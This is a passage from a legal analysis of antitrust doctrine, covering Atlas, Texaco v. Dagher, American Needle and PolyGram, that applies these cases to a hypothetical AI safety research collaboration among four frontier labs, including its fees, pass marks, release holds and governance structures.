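| Lab 1 | 30% | 900 |
| Lab 2 | 25% | 625 |
| Lab 3 | 20% | 400 |
| Lab 4 | 15% | 225 |
| Ten small firms with 1% each | 10% | 10 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **2,160** |

The index is more than three times as high as in the moving business, even with the four labs counted as separate competitors. If they stopped competing altogether, they would count as one firm with 90% of the market, and the index would be 8,110. A safety program would limit competition far less than that, but its members' combined share would still matter for any clause that limited how they compete in that market.

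Estimates for 2026 vary widely. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the index for usage of frontier models at about 1,150, spread over a dozen providers. US agencies now treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated 2,086 for the market for running language models, with OpenAI at 34% and the four largest firms at 81%. Du called this "moderately concentrated," based on an older cutoff of 2,500.

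A narrower market can look even more concentrated. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives Anthropic 32% of business usage through programming interfaces, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,049. The paper cautions that surveys of the business market measure different things, such as usage and paid subscriptions. None of these figures establishes the members' market share in a legal sense, but they make it very unlikely that four leading labs could claim a share as small as Atlas's.

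### Why market share may not be enough

Wald objected to making market share the whole test. She wrote that the Supreme Court had not decided rule-of-reason cases by share alone, and had considered the benefits of restraints even when the defendants had enormous shares. She also thought it premature to assume that only output and prices mattered in antitrust law. Bork had argued in a 1978 book that the law's only goal was efficiency, but other scholars believed that Congress also wanted to limit concentrated economic power and protect the freedom of individuals and small businesses. Wald preferred the traditional method, in which a judge weighs a restraint's harms against its benefits, even if it was untidy.

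Bork replied that she had not explained how to do the weighing. Courts can rarely measure and compare the two effects, so he thought they do better to draw inferences from market share. He found nothing to weigh in this case because a firm as small as Atlas could do no harm.

That conclusion depended on treating the whole country as one market. Wald pointed to evidence that Atlas had 30% or 40% of some local markets and 60% of one large one. Bork thought these figures meant little without evidence that Atlas could raise prices in those places, because competitors could respond by sending trucks from somewhere else.

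Moving extra capacity into frontier AI would be harder than sending a truck to another city, although outsiders have sometimes entered quickly. According to Du, the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market in 18 months, and introduced a reasoning model at 55 cents per million tokens when OpenAI's cost $15. The labs could use this to argue that their market shares overstate their power. A plaintiff might answer that many customers cannot use a Chinese provider, or that a cheaper model is no substitute for the best one. The court would then have to decide which products compete. Akimitsu notes that economists warn against inferring market power directly from concentration, partly because a firm may have a large share simply because it is good.

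Bork's approach to small ventures has nevertheless been quite successful. In Alston, the U.S. Supreme Court used the Atlas policy as its example of a restraint that a court can approve quickly, and said that ventures with such small market shares are usually incapable of harming competition. The American Antitrust Institute thinks that agreements can't reliably be judged harmless by a low share. It notes, for instance, that the agencies now investigate deals involving young competitors that are still small.

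This debate matters less to the labs than what happens to a venture that is too big for quick approval. A large share does not make a restraint illegal. Bork said that Atlas's policy would not necessarily have been illegal even if the index had been higher, partly because the merger guidelines apply a stricter test than Section 1 does. Plaintiffs also struggle to win under the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a count by a group of professors in which courts had rejected 809 of 897 claims since 1977 because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial anticompetitive effect. But a plaintiff with evidence of a large combined share starts in a much stronger position than Atlas's agents did.

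### How necessary a restraint must be

Almost any agreement could be a little narrower, so courts must decide how much unnecessary restriction to tolerate. Bork wanted them to tolerate a good deal. He conceded that it was debatable whether Atlas needed its policy as much as the composers in Broadcast Music needed their joint license. But he did not think judges should "calibrate degrees of reasonable necessity," because the legality of a business arrangement would then depend on fine judgments about efficiency.

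Sonia Sotomayor (2008), then an appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome in *Major League Baseball Properties v. Salvino, Inc.* She took a similar view of the threshold but left more for a court to examine afterward. The baseball clubs had given a joint company the exclusive right to license nearly all their trademarks, and they shared the profits equally. Salvino, which made sports collectibles, argued that the clubs could keep the joint company and also compete to sell licenses themselves.

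Sotomayor accepted that the arrangement removed price competition between the clubs. She still considered it reasonably necessary, because a club selling its own licenses could benefit from promotion by the league or the other clubs and might do less of its own. Even Salvino's expert could not say, without empirical analysis, whether ending the joint company's central control would lead to more licenses. In her view, a restraint did not have to be essential to the venture to be ancillary, and Salvino's claim that there were better ways to prevent free riding belonged in the later rule-of-reason inquiry.

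In Sotomayor's view, an ancillary restraint could still fail the rule of reason, and a venture's benefits could not justify a restraint that was not ancillary. Bork came closer to letting that classification decide the case, writing that if a venture was lawful, including in its size, its ancillary restraints should be lawful too.

In Alston, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of each side's position in this dispute. It quoted Bork's warning about degrees of necessity and said that businesses need not use the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate aim, since a skilled lawyer can usually imagine a less restrictive contract. But a plaintiff can still win at the third step of the rule of reason by showing that a substantially less restrictive alternative would achieve the aim equally well.

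The colleges' rules failed this test only in part. The trial court left in place the limits on payments unrelated to education because it accepted that unlimited payments of that kind might make college sports look professional and put off some fans. But nobody would mistake a graduate school scholarship or free tutoring for a professional salary, so limiting such benefits did nothing to protect the appeal of college sports. The trial court called these limits "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary," and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its order against them.

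The American Antitrust Institute would raise the threshold by having courts decide the "reasonably related" part of the two-part test before they consider necessity. For price fixing, bid rigging and market division, it would require an "organic connection", Judge Richard Posner's phrase, between the restraint and what the venture needs. An implausible claim of savings would not be enough. Without that connection, courts would apply the per se rule without considering market power.

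These standards can lead to different results for the same clause. Suppose members of a safety program agree to keep all joint findings secret for 90 days, and a plaintiff shows that 75 days would probably be enough. Neither Bork nor the Supreme Court in Alston would want a judge to strike down the clause over 15 days. But if most of the findings pose no security risk, the members could publish those at once and delay only the rest. Bork's footnote might still let the members delay everything, at least in a venture as small as Atlas, but under Alston a plaintiff could offer the narrower delay as a substantially less restrictive alternative.

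The labs also could not avoid the question by describing a restraint as part of their product. The colleges tried this in Alston, arguing that unpaid athletes made college sports distinctive. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a party cannot escape review by relabeling a restraint as a product feature. Four labs that sold their models under a shared safety mark would face the same difficulty if they claimed that a joint release hold was part of what the mark meant.

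### Free riding in the example program

The example program would have a real free-riding problem. A lab could hold back its best people and ideas, or exploit a rival's unreleased model, and still read every result. If the others expected this, they would hold back too, and the program would find fewer dangers than its members were willing to help find.

But the argument is weaker for safety research than for moving furniture. An agent that borrows a truck keeps someone else from using it, while a test for deceptive behavior does not wear out when another lab runs it. If the program exists to make AI safer, other labs serve that purpose by using its tests, even if they paid nothing. Free riding is a problem here only if it makes members contribute less, and they have their own reason to contribute because they need their models to work reliably. The members' argument would be more convincing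 with evidence, such as records showing that a lab had refused to share a model in an earlier project because nothing prevented misuse.

The Atlas policy is also a useful example for the labs to copy, because it restricted what the agents did with Atlas's resources but left them free to compete using their own. Clause C does much the same by limiting the use of shared model access and materials. Clause D is different because it bars members from doing separate research even with their own resources.

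Clause G, the release hold, is the hardest to explain as a cure for free riding. A lab that releases a dangerous model gains customers from the other members' caution only because they have agreed not to release their own models. The release is ordinary competition even if it breaks the agreement, so members who call it free riding are assuming the restraint they need to justify.

They would do better to argue from reputation. Atlas's agents profited from its good name, and a lab might similarly advertise its membership in the program while selling a model that had failed the joint tests. This could damage the program's credibility and make the other members less willing to pay for it. But the members could prevent that without stopping the sale, by forbidding the lab to use the program's name for that model. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that a standard-setting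 organization might deal with safety concerns within existing law. If such a body published its tests and left each lab to decide what to release, a plaintiff could point to it as another less restrictive alternative.

### Market share in the example program

Each clause would need its own analysis of market share, because the clauses affect different markets. The labs' share of AI sales matters for the advertising limits and the release hold. A court would consider the share of relevant researchers the labs employ for the non-solicitation clause, and how many other groups can do comparable work for the ban on separate research. Four labs might have 80% of sales but employ a much smaller share of AI safety researchers, many of whom could work at universities or nonprofits. The labs' share of researchers could also exceed their share of sales if the work requires access to frontier models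 that only a few companies have.

Bork wrote that the government would not even have challenged the merger if Atlas had bought all its agents, so he saw no reason to forbid the milder restraints in Atlas's contracts. A merger of four frontier labs would surely draw a challenge, so the labs cannot rely on this argument, Bork's simplest. That does not make their joint research unlawful, since they would still compete outside the program.

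The labs might still win quick approval for some of the program's rules. The U.S. Supreme Court said in Alston that even a sports league with market power can sometimes get such approval for rules it needs to produce a game at all. A rule on how the joint team runs its tests would be a good candidate. A basic confidentiality rule might be another, if no lab would share a model without one. The more a clause restricts what the members do on their own, the less this reasoning supports it.

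A program limited to small labs would be much easier to defend on market share. If four small labs together had 6% of sales, they could cite the Atlas case almost directly, because customers could turn to the companies with the other 94%. But the joint tests would miss the models that most people use. As leading labs join, the program becomes more valuable for safety, but its members have a harder time arguing that they lack the power to harm competition.

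## Texaco v. Dagher, 2006: decisions a venture makes about its own product

A joint venture must set a price for its own product. If competitors own the venture, that decision is literally an agreement between competitors on a price. The Supreme Court held in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006) that such an agreement is not illegal per se and that the ancillary restraints doctrine does not apply to it. The ruling supports clause A of the example program, under which the program sets its own research agenda and fees, but gives much less support to clauses that apply to the members' own models.

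### One price for two brands of gasoline

Texaco and Shell had long competed in refining gasoline and selling it to service stations. In 1998 they moved these operations in the western United States into a joint venture called Equilon, which sold gasoline under both brands. Shell took 56% of the venture's profits and losses and Texaco took 44%, regardless of which brand customers bought. The Federal Trade Commission and four states approved the deal after requiring the companies to sell some assets, but put no conditions on Equilon's prices.

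Texaco and Shell gasoline remained different products, with different additives and advertising. The companies thought of Texaco's customers as more rural and working-class, and Shell's as more affluent. But one person at Equilon set the price of both, and they cost the same in each area. While crude oil was near historic lows, Equilon raised its prices by 40 cents a gallon in Los Angeles and 30 cents in Seattle and Portland.

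Station owners sued for price fixing on behalf of a class of about 23,000. They relied entirely on the per se rule and the quick look, and disclaimed the full rule of reason. This spared them a long inquiry into the gasoline market, but left them with no other claim if both theories failed.

### How the Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine

The station owners lost in the trial court but won on appeal in the Ninth Circuit in *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc* (2004). Judge Stephen Reinhardt assumed that Equilon might be a legitimate venture, but he treated the single price as a separate restraint and asked whether it was reasonably necessary to the venture's legitimate aims.

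The companies gave two reasons for it. They said that charging different prices might expose them to lawsuits under a price discrimination law, but Reinhardt found that the law plainly did not apply to two distinct products. They also said that any real venture must be free to set its own prices, but he answered that companies could then create ventures as fronts for price fixing. The companies had expected Equilon and a sister venture in the East to save up to $800 million a year, but one of their executives testified that the savings had "nothing to do with pricing." Reinhardt concluded that the per se claim should go to trial.

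He illustrated his reasoning with an imaginary joint venture between Coca-Cola and Pepsi to research new soda flavors. If the companies also agreed on a minimum price for all the soda they sold, the research would not make that agreement legal. The example is a good one, but it differs from the case he was deciding. Coca-Cola and Pepsi would be fixing the price of drinks that each still sold separately, whereas Equilon was pricing its own gasoline.

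### Why the Supreme Court reversed

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Texaco and Shell no longer competed to sell gasoline to western service stations and instead took part in that market together as investors in Equilon. The station owners had apparently conceded that Equilon could have sold all its gasoline under one brand at one price without per se liability, and Thomas saw no reason to treat it worse for keeping two brands.

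Thomas also held that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong doctrine. The ancillary restraints doctrine governs the limits a venture places on "nonventure activities," meaning what its members do outside it, but the price of Equilon's gasoline was part of "the core activity of the joint venture itself." He added that the price would have passed the test anyway, because it was clearly ancillary to the sale of Equilon's own products.

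The Department of Justice had urged this result in its brief, *Texaco v. Dagher*, which explains the economics more fully than the Court did. Equilon's formation had already ended competition between the two brands in the West. An order to price them separately would not restore that competition, because one company would still control both prices. The department also knew of no earlier decision that had applied the doctrine to a venture's own conduct. The usual cases concerned conduct outside the venture, such as a card network's rule that its members could not issue certain competing cards, or an agreement by former law partners on where each could advertise.

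*Citizen Publishing* (1969) fits this distinction poorly. In that case, the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement between two Tucson newspapers that kept separate newsrooms but ran their business operations through a joint company, which fixed prices and pooled profits. Reinhardt thought the arrangement was much like Equilon. Thomas cited the case only as an example of restrictions on nonventure activities, without explaining why the newspapers' joint pricing counted as one.

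### What the Court left open

The per se rule does not apply to a venture's core decisions, and in *Dagher* the quick look did not apply either, but such a decision can still be unlawful under the rule of reason. The station owners had given up their rule-of-reason claim, so the Ninth Circuit ended the case in one sentence in *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc* (2006), and no court decided whether Equilon's single price had harmed competition.

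The Court also presumed that Equilon was lawful, because nobody had challenged its creation. A plaintiff who challenged it would have to prove under the rule of reason that it was anticompetitive. That is often the more important question. Equilon's creation ended the rivalry between Texaco and Shell in the West, and the single price followed from that. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the original plan would harm competition in seven markets, and required the asset sales for that reason.

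The Court did not decide whether Section 1 applies to joint ventures at all. It returned to that question in American Needle (2010), where it held that owners' joint decisions are not automatically exempt from Section 1 just because they make them through a separate entity.

### The program's fee and the members' prices

Suppose the example program builds a suite of safety tests and charges outside developers $50,000 to use it. The four labs have agreed on a price, but it is the price of the program's own product, so the fee is a core decision. The research agenda is also core, because members who vote to study deception this year and cyberattacks next year are deciding how to use the program's own staff and money. Even Reinhardt said his analysis would have been different for a venture that researched and sold a new product.

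The fee would be easier to challenge if one of the labs also sold its own safety tests. Texaco and Shell had left the market that Equilon served, and the Court relied on that fact. A lab with its own testing business would compete with the program it had invested in. The program would still need to set a fee, but a plaintiff could argue that the lab had voted for a high one to protect its own sales. If the labs also agreed on what each would charge for its own tests, they could not defend those prices as a core activity of the venture.

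Suppose the four labs agree to fund the safety research program by adding $2 a month to every subscription for their models. The agreement fixes part of the price of products that the program neither makes nor sells, which makes it very close to Reinhardt's soda example. The labs would have to show that the surcharge was ancillary, and they would probably fail, because the program could bill each member for its share of the costs. Each lab could decide for itself whether to raise its prices, absorb the cost or save money elsewhere.

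### Whether careful drafting can make a restraint core

The distinction gives firms an incentive to argue that a term is core, because they then don't have to show that it is reasonably necessary, whereas they may have to prove that any other term is ancillary. The American Antitrust Institute views ancillarity as a defense, and so does the Department of Justice (2026), which called it an affirmative defense in a February filing in a Florida case.

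Labs might therefore try to describe their venture as broadly as possible. Clause G, the release hold, plainly goes beyond a program whose stated purpose is "safety research." If the contract instead stated the purpose as "the safe development and release of frontier models," the labs could claim that setting release dates was part of the venture's core activity. Reinhardt's warning about fronts for price fixing would also apply to fronts for limiting output.

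The best reply is that Dagher depended on what Texaco and Shell had actually combined. They had put their western refining and marketing into Equilon, licensed their brands to it and stopped selling gasoline there separately. The Department of Justice noted that the Federal Trade Commission had reviewed the deal much as it would review a merger, and that nobody could seriously call it a sham. A broader purpose clause would not give the labs' program any of these features. The labs would still have pooled only money and 60 researchers, and each would still sell its own models and keep the revenue. To make model prices a core decision, the labs would have to combine their model businesses, and regulators would then examine the combination itself.

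The American Antitrust Institute thinks that few harmful collaborations can qualify as core, and that defendants usually argue instead that their restraints are ancillary. It gives no count, but its view fits Dagher, since few competitors combine as completely as Texaco and Shell did in the West. The harder cases involve firms that pool valuable assets and share revenue but remain separate businesses.

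### The American–JetBlue alliance

American Airlines and JetBlue formed such a venture in 2020. Under their Northeast Alliance, they pooled airport gates and takeoff slots, coordinated their schedules in Boston and New York, and shared revenue so that neither would care whose plane a passenger chose. They had previously competed on 29 nonstop routes to and from the two cities. The contracts left each airline to set its own fares.

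The federal government, six states and the District of Columbia sued American Airlines and JetBlue over their partnership in 2021. The airlines lost after a month-long trial, and Koenig (2023) reported in *American Airlines, JetBlue alliance was ‘a naked agreement not to compete ...’* that they had to abandon the partnership. The judge used the word "naked" but applied the rule of reason because the plaintiffs had not brought a per se claim. He found that the airlines had divided at least thirteen markets involving LaGuardia Airport, with one airline leaving each route to the other, and that total service had fallen in some markets.

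American lost its appeal to the First Circuit in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* (2024). It argued that joint ventures are usually lawful, but the judges replied that the label "says little," since one could call price fixing a joint venture too. They accepted that an ancillary division of markets may escape the per se rule, but the airlines' division of routes was "central, not ancillary," which counted against them.

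That is hard to reconcile with the wording of Dagher, where the defendants benefited because the challenged practice was core to the venture. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that supported American, accused the First Circuit of defying the Supreme Court. It argued that courts use the doctrine only to choose the mode of analysis, so the doctrine should not have been applied in a case where everyone had already accepted the rule of reason.

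The center's criticism of the First Circuit's reasoning has merit, but the result is consistent with Dagher. The station owners had accepted Equilon and attacked one of its prices, whereas the government attacked the airlines' alliance itself. Dagher calls for the rule of reason in such a case, and the alliance was judged under that rule. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* explains that by "central" the judges seemed to mean that dividing routes was the essence of the deal, not a means to some other useful collaboration. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Airlines Group Inc. v. United States*. That refusal doesn't endorse the First Circuit's decision, so the tension in the wording remains.

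In its brief, the government distinguished a 1983 case in which two aircraft makers had divided sales of a fighter jet they had developed together. That agreement covered only products the venture had created, while the airlines had reduced competition in services they already offered. A new test suite is like the jet, but the labs' models are like the airlines' flights, because the labs would develop and sell them without the program.

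American's arrangement with Alaska Airlines shows what the labs could do instead. The two airlines sold seats on each other's flights and shared some revenue, but did not coordinate schedules or capacity on routes where they overlapped. The trial judge was willing to assume only one benefit for American and JetBlue's customers, more flexible loyalty rewards, and he thought a deal like the one with Alaska could have provided it. A plaintiff would surely point out that labs could likewise share tests and findings without coordinating releases.

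Other courts have looked at how a restraint relates to the joint work. PYMNTS's *US* reports that the Sixth Circuit sided 2–1 with four hospital systems that ran a joint venture, because their conduct was plausibly related to its efficiency-enhancing purpose. The legal handbook chapter *Joint Ventures* describes a ruling less favorable to the defendants in *Snow v. Align Technology*, a case about two suppliers of dental aligners. The trial court let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a naked agreement, but it did not decide whether the allegation was true.

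### When a pass mark governs the members' products

Suppose the program's test suite scores each model out of 100, and the members vote to set the pass mark at 80. This appears to be a core decision, because any test needs scoring rules. But when they vote, the members may know that one lab's next model has scored 78 and would fail.

If the labs have also promised not to release a model that fails, that promise is not core. It restricts what each lab may do with its own product, so it is a version of clause G even if it appears in the program's scoring manual.

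The members are in a much better position if they have made no such promise and large customers refuse to buy models that fail. A lab with a score of 78 may then hold its model back because it expects few sales. The pass mark would still have a large effect on the market, but customers would cause that effect by relying on a test they trusted. A court could reasonably treat the mark as core and still condemn it under the rule of reason, for example if a plaintiff found messages in which the members agreed to raise the mark from 75 to 80 to delay a cheap new model.

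The dispute would be harder if the contract let every lab release a failing model, but none ever did. The airline case suggests the contract would not settle the matter. American and JetBlue had promised to make their own decisions about capacity, yet they could not write a joint schedule without cooperating on capacity. They also ignored some of the contract's terms. JetBlue owed American more than $200 million under the revenue-sharing formula for 2021, and American accepted $27 million. The trial judge took this as a reason to doubt that the contract's other safeguards would work.

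The labs could fairly answer that four careful companies might each decide on their own not to sell a model that had failed a good test. A court would find this easier to believe if researchers with no role in product launches had chosen the pass mark, and if the labs had never discussed release dates. The program could also publish the scores without a pass mark and let each developer and customer decide whether 78 is good enough.

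## American Needle, 2010: a separate entity does not remove the question

The four labs could set up a separate organization to run their program and argue that its decisions are its own. Section 1 covers only agreements, so it would not apply to those decisions if the organization counted as one firm. The teams of the National Football League (NFL) made this argument about a company that licensed their trademarks. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010).

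### An exclusive license for hats

The NFL has 32 separately owned teams, each with its own name, colors and logo. Until 1963, each team made its own deals with companies that wanted to put its logo on caps and jerseys. The teams then formed a company, NFL Properties, to license their trademarks together. They gave most of the revenue to charity or shared it equally. Teams could withdraw from the arrangement, and some had tried to.

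For decades NFL Properties licensed several hat makers at once, including American Needle, which held a license for more than 20 years. In December 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licenses, and Reebok won the bidding for a ten-year exclusive license to make hats for all 32 teams. American Needle lost its license and sued in 2004, arguing that the teams were competitors who had conspired to shut out other hat makers.

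The teams replied that they acted as a single entity when they licensed their logos. A company that owns a trademark can usually license it to one hat maker and turn away the rest. If the teams counted as one company, they could do the same with all 32 teams' logos.

### Copperweld and the single-entity defense

The defense comes from *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). Copperweld had bought Regal, a steel tubing maker, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal executive founded a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that was going to supply the competitor's tubing mill. The supplier backed out, and the competitor opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other and awarded damages that came to about $7.5 million after tripling.

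The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under Section 1 because they have "a complete unity of interest." Regal's previous owner had run the same business as an internal division, and a company can't conspire with its own division. The Court saw no reason for separate incorporation to change that.

The Court admitted that this leaves a gap in the law. One large firm can restrain trade just as much as two smaller firms acting together, but Section 1 applies only to the two. The large firm breaks the Sherman Act only if it monopolizes a market or threatens to. The Court thought Congress had good reason to accept the gap, since companies might compete less hard if judges could review every decision they made. The single-entity defense is therefore more valuable to defendants than a good justification, because it ends a Section 1 case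 before a judge considers whether the restraint was reasonable.

*Copperweld* itself would not help the labs, because no lab would wholly own the program. The Court expressly left open whether its rule applies when a parent owns only part of an affiliate. But lower courts extended the rule to other kinds of affiliated businesses, and the NFL (2009) relied on it before the Supreme Court.

### Why the Seventh Circuit accepted the defense

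The NFL won in the trial court and again in the Seventh Circuit. Judge Kanne (2008), in *American Needle, Incorporated v. National Football League, et al*, thought a league could be one firm for some purposes and many for others. For example, fans may see a single source of entertainment, while a player looking for a job sees separate employers. Judge Kanne therefore considered only the licensing of logos.

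American Needle argued that the test should be whether the teams could compete with one another in licensing. Kanne disagreed, because even an ordinary company contains people with competing interests. He then reasoned that no team can produce a football game alone, and called the opposite claim a "Zen riddle: Who wins when a football team plays itself?" He concluded that because the teams could only produce football together, only one source of economic power controlled its promotion, which included licensing logos. The teams had also licensed their logos jointly since 1963.

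Teams' need to cooperate to play games is a weak argument for licensing hats jointly, because the Saints can put their logo on a cap without asking the Colts.

### Independent centers of decision-making

Under Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion for the Supreme Court, a court looks past the legal form and asks whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking." It does if the parties are separate economic actors with separate interests, so that their agreement deprives the market of actual or potential competition.

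The teams met this description. They had different owners and managers, and they competed for fans, players and ticket revenue. To a company making hats, the Saints and the Colts were two possible suppliers of valuable trademarks.

Stevens rejected the argument that the teams were one firm because they had to cooperate. He pointed out that an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers still falls under Section 1, even though a nut is useless without a bolt. He also doubted that the teams needed to license their logos together. Any cartel could call its output a joint product and claim that its members had to cooperate to make it.

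Nor did the long history of joint licensing help. Competitors may have stopped competing because of the very agreement that someone is now challenging.

Stevens acknowledged that NFL Properties was a harder question than the teams themselves, because it was a separate corporation with its own management and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. But the teams made its licensing decisions, and each team still owned its own trademarks and considered its own profits as well as the company's when it voted. Stevens compared this to *United States v. Sealy* (1967), in which mattress makers controlled a company that assigned each of them a territory. The Court there had looked to "the identity of the persons who act, rather than the label of their hats."

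He added that a joint company can even be a better way to run a cartel, because central management makes it harder for a member to cheat. So even if the labs see a strong central organization as a sign that their program is serious, a plaintiff might see it as a way to enforce an illegal agreement.

### What the need to cooperate achieves

The teams' need to cooperate still mattered, but at a later stage. Stevens wrote that when a product can't exist without some restraints on competition, courts apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and the agreement is likely to survive. Football teams, for instance, have to agree on a schedule, and they have a legitimate interest in keeping their competition balanced. Quoting an earlier case, Stevens added that a court can sometimes apply the rule of reason "in the twinkling of an eye."

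Frontier labs have a weaker version of this argument, because a lab can test its own model but a football team can't play a game alone. Still, a lab can't have researchers from three rivals, who know different attacks, examine its unreleased model unless those rivals cooperate. If that review is the program's product, the labs can argue that it requires cooperation and some rules about access. As with the hats, though, that would not justify every other restraint in the contract.

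### How the case ended

The Supreme Court had decided only that Section 1 applied, so the case went back to the trial court. In 2005, a judge there had dismissed the claim that the exclusive license was illegal per se, and American Needle now asked for quick-look review. According to the law firm Orrick, in three rulings on April 4, 2014, the court denied that request but also refused to end the case in the defendants' favor. The defendants had argued that American Needle had no evidence of a relevant market and could not link its losses to the Reebok license.

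By then the two sides had exchanged a huge number of documents and questioned sixteen witnesses under oath, six of them experts, according to American Needle, the NFL and Reebok's *Status Report for Reassigned Case* (2015). They expected a three-week jury trial that October. They instead settled in principle in February 2015, and the judge dismissed the case on March 12, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' docket, *Amer Needle Inc v. New Orleans, et al* (2015). Sports Business Daily's *NFL Ready To Settle Long-Standing Licensing Lawsuit Filed By American Needle* (2015) reported that the NFL would pay an undisclosed sum and keep its licensing system.

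No court ever decided whether the Reebok license harmed competition, even though the lawsuit lasted more than ten years, longer than the license's planned term. A lab that loses the single-entity argument may still have done nothing illegal, but finding out could take a similarly long and expensive case.

### The program as a bare contract

The simplest form for the example program is a contract among the four labs, with no new organization. All seven clauses would then clearly be agreements among the labs. Later decisions that the labs make together under the contract, such as a committee vote to lengthen the publication embargo, would also be agreements.

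Each lab would still make many decisions alone, such as whether to delay its own model after reading the joint findings. A delay would look less independent if the lab had first asked the other three what they planned to do.

Clause D, the ban on separate research, would itself have ended competition between the labs in safety research. The labs' one remaining argument might be that, after two years under the clause, they no longer competed in that research, so the program had no competition to restrict. Stevens's answer about the history of joint licensing applies to this argument too.

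A bare contract puts the labs at no real disadvantage legally. They could defend each clause as ancillary to their research, just as they could under a more elaborate structure, but they would have to make that defense from the start.

### A nonprofit run by lab executives

If the labs created a nonprofit with its own name, bank account and managing director, and a board made up of one executive from each lab, it would be close to NFL Properties. Its nonprofit status would make little difference. The NFL teams had given away much of their licensing revenue, and Stevens cited earlier cases in which the Court had applied Section 1 to associations of dentists and engineers. So the Frontier Model Forum's nonprofit status doesn't by itself put its members' joint decisions beyond Section 1.

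Board decisions about the labs' own products and staff would most clearly count as agreements among competitors. Suppose the board votes three to one to hold back the fourth lab's model under clause G. The lab owns the model and could sell it without the nonprofit, just as each team could have licensed its own logo. The three executives in the majority also work for companies that might gain customers from the delay. A court could easily treat their vote as an agreement among those companies, even if the nonprofit issued the decision. The same is true of votes on advertising or recruitment.

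Decisions about the nonprofit's own affairs are less certain, because Stevens carefully limited his statements about NFL Properties to its marketing of the teams' separately owned property. The law firm Pillsbury read the opinion as allowing some of a joint venture's decisions to count as those of a single firm, but thought the scope of this protection was unclear and perhaps narrow. The American Antitrust Institute wants the agencies to say that every collaboration between competitors falls under Section 1, even one that forms a single entity.

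This disagreement hardly matters when the board picks an accountant, but it could matter when the board sets the research agenda. An executive whose lab is weak in cybersecurity might prefer that the program study something else, and her vote would then reflect her lab's interests.

In *American Needle*, the federal government proposed a test that might have helped with such decisions. Under the test, firms' decisions about operations they have "effectively merged" would not count as conspiracy, as long as those decisions didn't significantly affect competition outside the operations. The Court did not adopt the test, and said the teams would have failed it anyway because they could go back to licensing their own trademarks at any time. The labs would have a similar problem, because their 60 researchers remain employees of the separate labs and return to them after three years. A cautious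 lawyer would therefore assume that the agenda is an agreement among the labs, and defend it as reasonable.

In *American Needle* the Court decided whether there was an agreement at all, while in *Dagher* it decided whether a venture's price for its own product needed a separate justification. The nonprofit's $50,000 fee for its tests, set by four lab executives, could therefore be an agreement under *American Needle* and still be a core decision under *Dagher*.

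### An institute with independent directors

The labs could give up control altogether by donating, say, $200 million to an institute whose directors have no ties to any lab and choose their own successors. The institute would hire its own researchers and decide what to study, how to score its tests, what to charge and when to publish.

Those decisions would probably belong to the institute alone. The U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to the teams' control of NFL Properties, and here the labs would not control the institute. But the Court did not say that giving up control would always be enough. Wolters Kluwer's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* observes that the ruling could rest on alternative rationales, and Justice Stevens stressed the teams' ownership of their trademarks as well as their control of the company. The labs would still own their models, so the institute's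 decisions about its own tests are legally much safer than its decisions about the labs' products.

Some agreements among the labs would also remain, including the one on who pays what and any promises they exchanged while reaching it. If they promised one another not to recruit the institute's researchers, that would be an agreement among the labs even though the institute's directors had no part in it.

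The institute would also need contracts with the labs. Because it is a separate organization, each of these contracts would also be an agreement under Section 1. Most should be easy to defend. For example, each lab could let the institute test an unreleased model on condition that nobody outside the institute sees it. This would protect the lab's secrets without the labs having to promise each other anything.

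A promise to hold back a model that fails would be much riskier. Felstead considers a version of the coordinated pause in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this "more defensible" than a formal agreement among the labs. But if one lab's failed test also stops work at another lab, he thinks the contracts still function like coordination. A plaintiff would want to know whether each lab signed because the others did. If no contract took effect until all four labs had signed, it would be hard to call them separate decisions.

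Courts have not settled how to treat competitors who each deal with the same outsider. The American Antitrust Institute criticizes a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision holding that competitors' separate contracts with a pricing software company were not subject to Section 1. It argues that rivals can use such a company to combine their decisions without talking to each other. The labs could cite the decision, but a court that disagreed with it would be tempted to apply Section 1 to an arrangement in which a safety institute told four companies when to release their products.

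The timing of the labs' payments matters too. If the labs paid $50 million a year instead of $200 million at the start, the directors would have to worry about next year's money. A single lab that stopped paying because it disliked a test result would be acting alone. If all four threatened to stop unless the institute delayed a report, they would be making a new agreement, and the directors' independence would not be a defense.

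The labs might find real independence hard to accept. The institute could publish an embarrassing finding about a model one of them was about to launch, or spend three years on a problem none of them considered urgent. The labs could ask for a veto over publications or a say in the agenda, but each power they kept would make the institute look more like NFL Properties.

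## PolyGram, 2005: promises about products outside the venture

The record companies PolyGram and Warner had a genuine joint venture to sell a new album by the Three Tenors, the opera singers José Carreras, Plácido Domingo and Luciano Pavarotti. To protect the new album's sales, they agreed to stop discounting and advertising two older Three Tenors albums that they sold separately, one owned by PolyGram and the other by Warner. Nobody challenged the venture itself, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against PolyGram in 2003 over the agreement on the older albums. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that ruling in *Polygram Holding, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2005), in an opinion by Judge Douglas Ginsburg.

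Clause F of the example program is a similar promise. It forbids members from advertising their safety records against one another, which limits how the labs sell models that the program neither makes nor owns.

### The moratorium on the older albums

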